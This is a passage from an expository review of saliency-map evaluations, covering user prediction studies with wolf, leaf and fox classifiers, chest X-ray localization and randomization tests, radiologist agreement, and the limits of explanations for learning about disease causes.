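Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used this idea to test saliency maps with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures along with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Showing maps at this stage could have given away the answers without helping anyone understand the network.

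There were three tasks, each with about 240 participants in eight groups:

- In the wolf task, the network told wolves from huskies by the background. Half of the pictures showed mistakes, so knowing the animals was no help.
- In the leaf task, the network separated two plant families whose leaves non-experts can't tell apart by shape.
- In the fox task, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the pictures showed mistakes.

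One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what tends to catch the eye, made without the network, to control for the possibility that any colorful map makes people pay more attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds, with an asterisk for a significant improvement over no map.

| Map | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
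| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |

The best evidence that saliency maps help people is that Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the wolf task by 21 percentage points, while maps that did not depend on the network gave no such benefit. This result agrees with the 2020 study in which gradient maps made people doubt a dog classifier that relied on backgrounds.

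No method helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the network's evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights snow makes the rule obvious, but when a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their size, shape or color. To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and some other difference between them could account for the result.

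Better scores on a deletion test weren't associated with greater usefulness either. The relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. A developer therefore can't use a deletion score to predict whether a map will help people. Because deletion is an unreliable measure of faithfulness, this result doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful.

### Finding disease on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use saliency maps to show where a network has found a disease, although the network was trained only to predict whether the disease is present. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and the other had boxes around pneumonia.

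To score a map, they gradually lowered the threshold for highlighting a pixel. At each threshold, they calculated precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline) and recall (the share of the outline that is highlighted). The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it roughly equals the share of the picture inside the outline.

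| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all outlines in the other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image. It was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline, which is the same for every patient. For locating the disease, a network trained on outlines is the better choice, and Arun and colleagues recommend it.

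They also randomized the network's weights and compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same type. The table shows the results for pneumothorax.

| Method | Location, compared with the average outline | Weight randomization | Similarity between two trained networks above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | worse | fails | no |
| SmoothGrad | worse | fails | no |
| Integrated gradients | worse | fails | no |
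| Smoothed integrated gradients | worse | fails | no |
| Grad-CAM | about equal | passes | no |
| Guided backpropagation | about equal | passes | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | about equal | passes | yes |
| XRAI | better | fails | yes |

The randomization results are nearly the reverse of those on photographs, where the gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. The threshold probably explains much of this. A method passed if its maps from the trained and random networks were less alike, as measured by SSIM, than its maps of two different patients. Chest X-rays all show ribs and lungs in about the same places, so a method that traces edges produces similar maps for different patients, which makes the threshold easy to meet. Noisy maps are less alike across patients, so the threshold is harder to meet. When other researchers applied the same four criteria to X-rays of arms, only the gradient,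 integrated gradients and smoothed integrated gradients passed the randomization test, though all three had failed it on pneumothorax.

XRAI scored well for localization and similarity, but it failed the randomization test on both collections, so those scores are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. It takes its regions from the image, which would make its maps similar whatever the network had learned. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with a random network than with the trained one, so much of a localization score can come from the image alone.

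As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the explanations of separately trained networks don't have to match. Networks trained to outline pneumothorax produced outlines with a similarity of 0.976, far higher than any saliency method achieved. But this is partly because most of each X-ray lies outside the outline, so the images being compared are nearly empty and look alike.

### Agreement with a radiologist

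Radiologists don't always agree on where a disease begins and ends, so a fair test should compare saliency maps with how closely experts match each other. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients in CheXpert, a large public collection, and three others independently outlined the same findings. Overlap was the area shared by two outlines divided by their combined area. Of seven saliency methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the first pair's outlines, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than theirs, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29% less often.

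Results varied widely around this average. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which tend to be small, but more than twice as high for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Maps did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

A low overlap doesn't show that a map is unfaithful. Suppose a network detects pneumothorax by looking for the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map highlights the tube, which overlaps poorly with the radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung but gives the hospital the warning it needs that the network relies on the tube. An unfaithful map that highlights the edge of the lung gets a high overlap score and hides this reliance.

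Overlap therefore depends both on whether the network uses the same evidence as the radiologist and on whether the map shows that evidence correctly. For example, the network was very good at recognizing implanted and inserted devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. It gave a higher score to a random X-ray with a device than to a random one without about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the network uses other signs that a patient has a device, or the map misses what the network uses, and overlap doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

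Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, avoided this ambiguity by changing the X-rays and watching both the predictions and the maps. They altered images so that a commercial prototype's accuracy, measured by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. An unchanged map may still overlap well with the disease, but it can't explain why the predictions got worse.

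### Newer clinical evaluations

Recent medical papers still often report how plausible clinicians find the maps. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the result doesn't show what the maps look like when the network is wrong. A high rating also shows only that the maps look plausible to clinicians, not that they reflect how the network made its predictions.

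Results also vary greatly between networks. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model each came from. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), which used a different network, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion in 91% of images.

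The lung cancer study also measured whether the maps helped. Three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one per reader, and they read about 25% faster. But the readers always saw the maps second, so they may have improved partly because they had already studied the same images. Colin and colleagues criticized an earlier user study for the same reason and assigned each participant to only one condition. A better clinical test would also include a group that sees the network's prediction without a map, because a heatmap over a suspicious spot also reveals the network's conclusion.

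### From the network to the disease

Scientists often want to use an explanation to learn about the disease rather than the network. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this takes more than an accurate network and a faithful explanation. Accuracy measures how well the network's predictions match actual outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Neither tests whether the way the network makes its predictions corresponds to the process that produces those outcomes.

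DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did, so the maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers. But the networks had learned differences between the sources of the images, and their performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

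In the second case, the misleading feature works everywhere. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, a network can use their position instead of the disease and pass every test on data from new hospitals. Only an unusual sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose the difference. In the third case, the network gives the right answer for every possible input, but its internal steps differ from those in nature.

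The second case can arise with a risk factor in an importance ranking. Suppose that half the patients in a hospital's records smoke, and that all the smokers and nobody else have stained fingers and a certain disease. A network could predict the disease perfectly from the stains alone. Shuffling the stains would raise its error rate from 0 to 50%, while shuffling the smoking column would not change it. Permutation importance would therefore rank the stains first, which would be faithful to the network. A second network that used only smoking would be just as accurate but have the opposite ranking.

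Someone who took the first ranking to show what causes the disease would advise patients to wash their hands. More records wouldn't correct the mistake unless they included smokers with clean fingers or nonsmokers with stained ones. A trial in which some smokers cleaned their fingers would settle the question, as would knowledge of how smoke damages the body, but the network and its explanation provide neither. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided researchers check them against such outside evidence. They also consider building known causes into the network. This can help, but researchers are then assuming those causes rather than learning them from the model.

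The argument is convincing for the first two cases. The third is weaker against importance rankings and dependence plots, because these describe only how outputs depend on inputs, not the steps in between. A network that correctly predicted the effects of changing people's smoking or cleaning their fingers would have to respond to smoking and ignore the stains, so a faithful ranking would put smoking first. The ranking still wouldn't explain how smoking causes the disease. Researchers would also need experiments or other evidence about the people themselves to know that the network predicted these effects correctly.
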